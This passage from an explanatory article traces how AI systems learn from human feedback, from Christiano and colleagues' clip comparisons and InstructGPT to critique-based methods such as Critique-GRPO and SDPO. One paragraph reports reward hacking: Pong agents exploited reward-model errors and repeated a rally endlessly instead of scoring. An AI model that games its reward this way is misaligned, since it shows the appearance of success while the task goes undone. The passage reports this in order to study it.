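2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. They can also call the two equal or decline to compare them.
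3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that would explain the person's choices.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the totals are 2 and 1, this gives 73%. If the person chooses the second clip anyway, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the 73% to 71%.

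Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer the average question. The experiments required the following amounts of feedback:

| Task | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard simulated robot tasks | 700 each | About 35 to 60 minutes |
| Atari games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Under an hour |
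| Running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Not reported |

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on the simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari varied more. In Enduro, the agent outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

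TAMER had already used a learned model to stand in for the trainer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, acknowledges that others had explored human feedback before and describes the advance as scaling it up. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic method to work on preferences by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and their way of asking questions to Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They cite TAMER and COACH as related work with a less similar algorithm, so the resemblance to TAMER doesn't show that their method descended from it.

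Their experiments also support two of the differences from TAMER. On the simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact numerical scores, although neither was consistently better on Atari. The model also learned more per answer from comparisons of clips than from comparisons of single moments.

A third difference is that Christiano and colleagues' agent, unlike a TAMER agent, adds up predicted reward over time. It can therefore exploit mistakes in the reward model, which brought back the old problem of reward loops. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this, because people could judge the agent's current behavior.

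Developers later applied the same approach to language models. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, people wrote example answers and ranked answers the model produced. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. Poole and Lee count InstructGPT and ChatGPT as interactive reinforcement learning, and by that definition the field is no longer small.

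| | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The latest action | Two short clips | Several complete answers |
| What the model predicts | Approval of an action | Reward at each step | The quality of a whole answer |
| What the agent pursues | The next approval | Reward added up over time | A high score for the answer |
| When people judge | While the agent acts | From recordings, throughout training | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

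This training kept the learned stand-in for human judgement and the principle that a teacher doesn't have to be able to do the task. It dropped the live trainer, the judgement of single actions and the reason for each judgement, so the model might receive one number for an answer of several hundred words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number. Even when early studies collected critiques, they often kept only the improved answers as training data.

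The spread of preference training therefore explains what happened to evaluative feedback better than what happened to advice and explanations, which came back into use only when models could read them.

### Training on critiques

Many developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are right, those two get an advantage of +0.75 each and the other six get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

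Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested whether critiques could help a model that had stopped improving with rewards alone. The model still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. It corrected its answers to 7% of those questions when told only that the answers were wrong, and to 55% when given step-by-step critiques from another model.

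Their method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise its answers when all its first answers to a question are wrong. It then trains the model on the first answers and a selection of the revisions, preferring correct ones. It gives more weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

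| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best method with rewards only | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, with only a verdict of right or wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The critiques' content accounts for only part of the total gains of 4.4 and 3.8 percentage points. With the same algorithm, step-by-step critiques scored 2.5 and 2.2 points higher than bare verdicts. When the researchers added the method's parts one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, language feedback contributed 0.6 points at first, and the extra weight on unlikely text contributed 3.1. These parts may depend on each other, since the extra weight applies to revisions that the critiques made possible.

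The averages also depend heavily on two competition tests with only 40 and 30 questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, these two tests account for more than four fifths of the gain over rewards alone. On the other six tests, the average gain was 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on logic puzzles. The model also answers, reads a critique and revises, but the researchers wanted its first attempt to be better, without a critique, and tried two methods. One trains the model to give the revised answer when it sees only the original question. The other trains it to predict the critique, much as Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations.

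The first method compares each revision with the model's first attempts. Suppose one of eight first attempts is right, and all eight revisions are. Each revision then has an advantage of 0.875. If the revisions were compared only with each other, each would have an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

| First-attempt score | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
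|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

On these three tests, just showing critiques to the model during ordinary reinforcement learning made it better at revising, but its first attempts were about as good as with rewards alone. On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, this simpler approach raised the score from 12.5% to 95.0%.

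Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the model was right. The method that learns from revisions then did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. Some of the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge, conveyed in its critiques, which a human teacher would have to supply some other way.

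### When the early lead disappears again

A program's error messages can also serve as feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer without feedback. The teacher sees the feedback, and sometimes a correct answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the student's answer. The advantage of a token is

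log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is about −2.1, so training makes that token less likely. This penalizes particular parts of an answer, whereas GRPO gives every part the same advantage. On a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

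Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, found that those programming tests had used the same problems for training and evaluation, though with some additional checks of each solution. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems held out. After 200 training steps, scores on the new problems had changed as follows:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
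| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first on the problems in its training set. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on the two Qwen models, but on Olmo SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems. The Qwen results resemble TAMER's Tetris experiment, where TAMER also learned faster at first and was later overtaken.

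One possible cause is that a teacher who has seen the solution writes with more confidence than the student should. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing a model's expressions of uncertainty too strongly can substantially harm its reasoning, even if every training example is correct.

These results don't contradict the gains from critiques in the other two studies. SDPO replaces the objective of maximising reward, while Critique-GRPO and Song and colleagues' methods keep that objective and add critiques. Knox and Stone's experiments with key presses had also favoured leaving intact what the agent learned from reward. But the studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that keeping the reward objective caused the difference in results.

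### From laboratory critiques to users

At least one company already uses corrections in words to train a commercial product. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model may take hundreds of actions before it receives a reward, so the reward contains little information about any single mistake. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training system inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. It then trains the model, for that step only, to act as it would have with the hint. The rest of the training still uses reward. This resembles a correction from a human teacher, but Cursor has published no comparison with and without the hints, so their contribution is unknown.

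Users can also give feedback without setting aside time to teach. In another account of its training, Cursor describes collecting billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current model and producing a new version every five hours. This largely removes the cost of hiring someone to watch, at least for a company with many users. But Cursor condenses the interactions into reward signals, so any reasons users gave may be lost again.

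Teaching takes even less human effort when models write the critiques, but as with earlier simulated teachers, it is uncertain whether the results will carry over to people. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a language model in place of a human expert. Its comments improved the reward models built from Qwen3-8B. With the stronger Haiku 4.5, adding the comments to the model's instructions generally worked no better than giving it good instructions without them.

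People may still notice things a model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers with and without users' comments. With the comments, a significantly larger share of the improvements were to the answer's content and not just its style.
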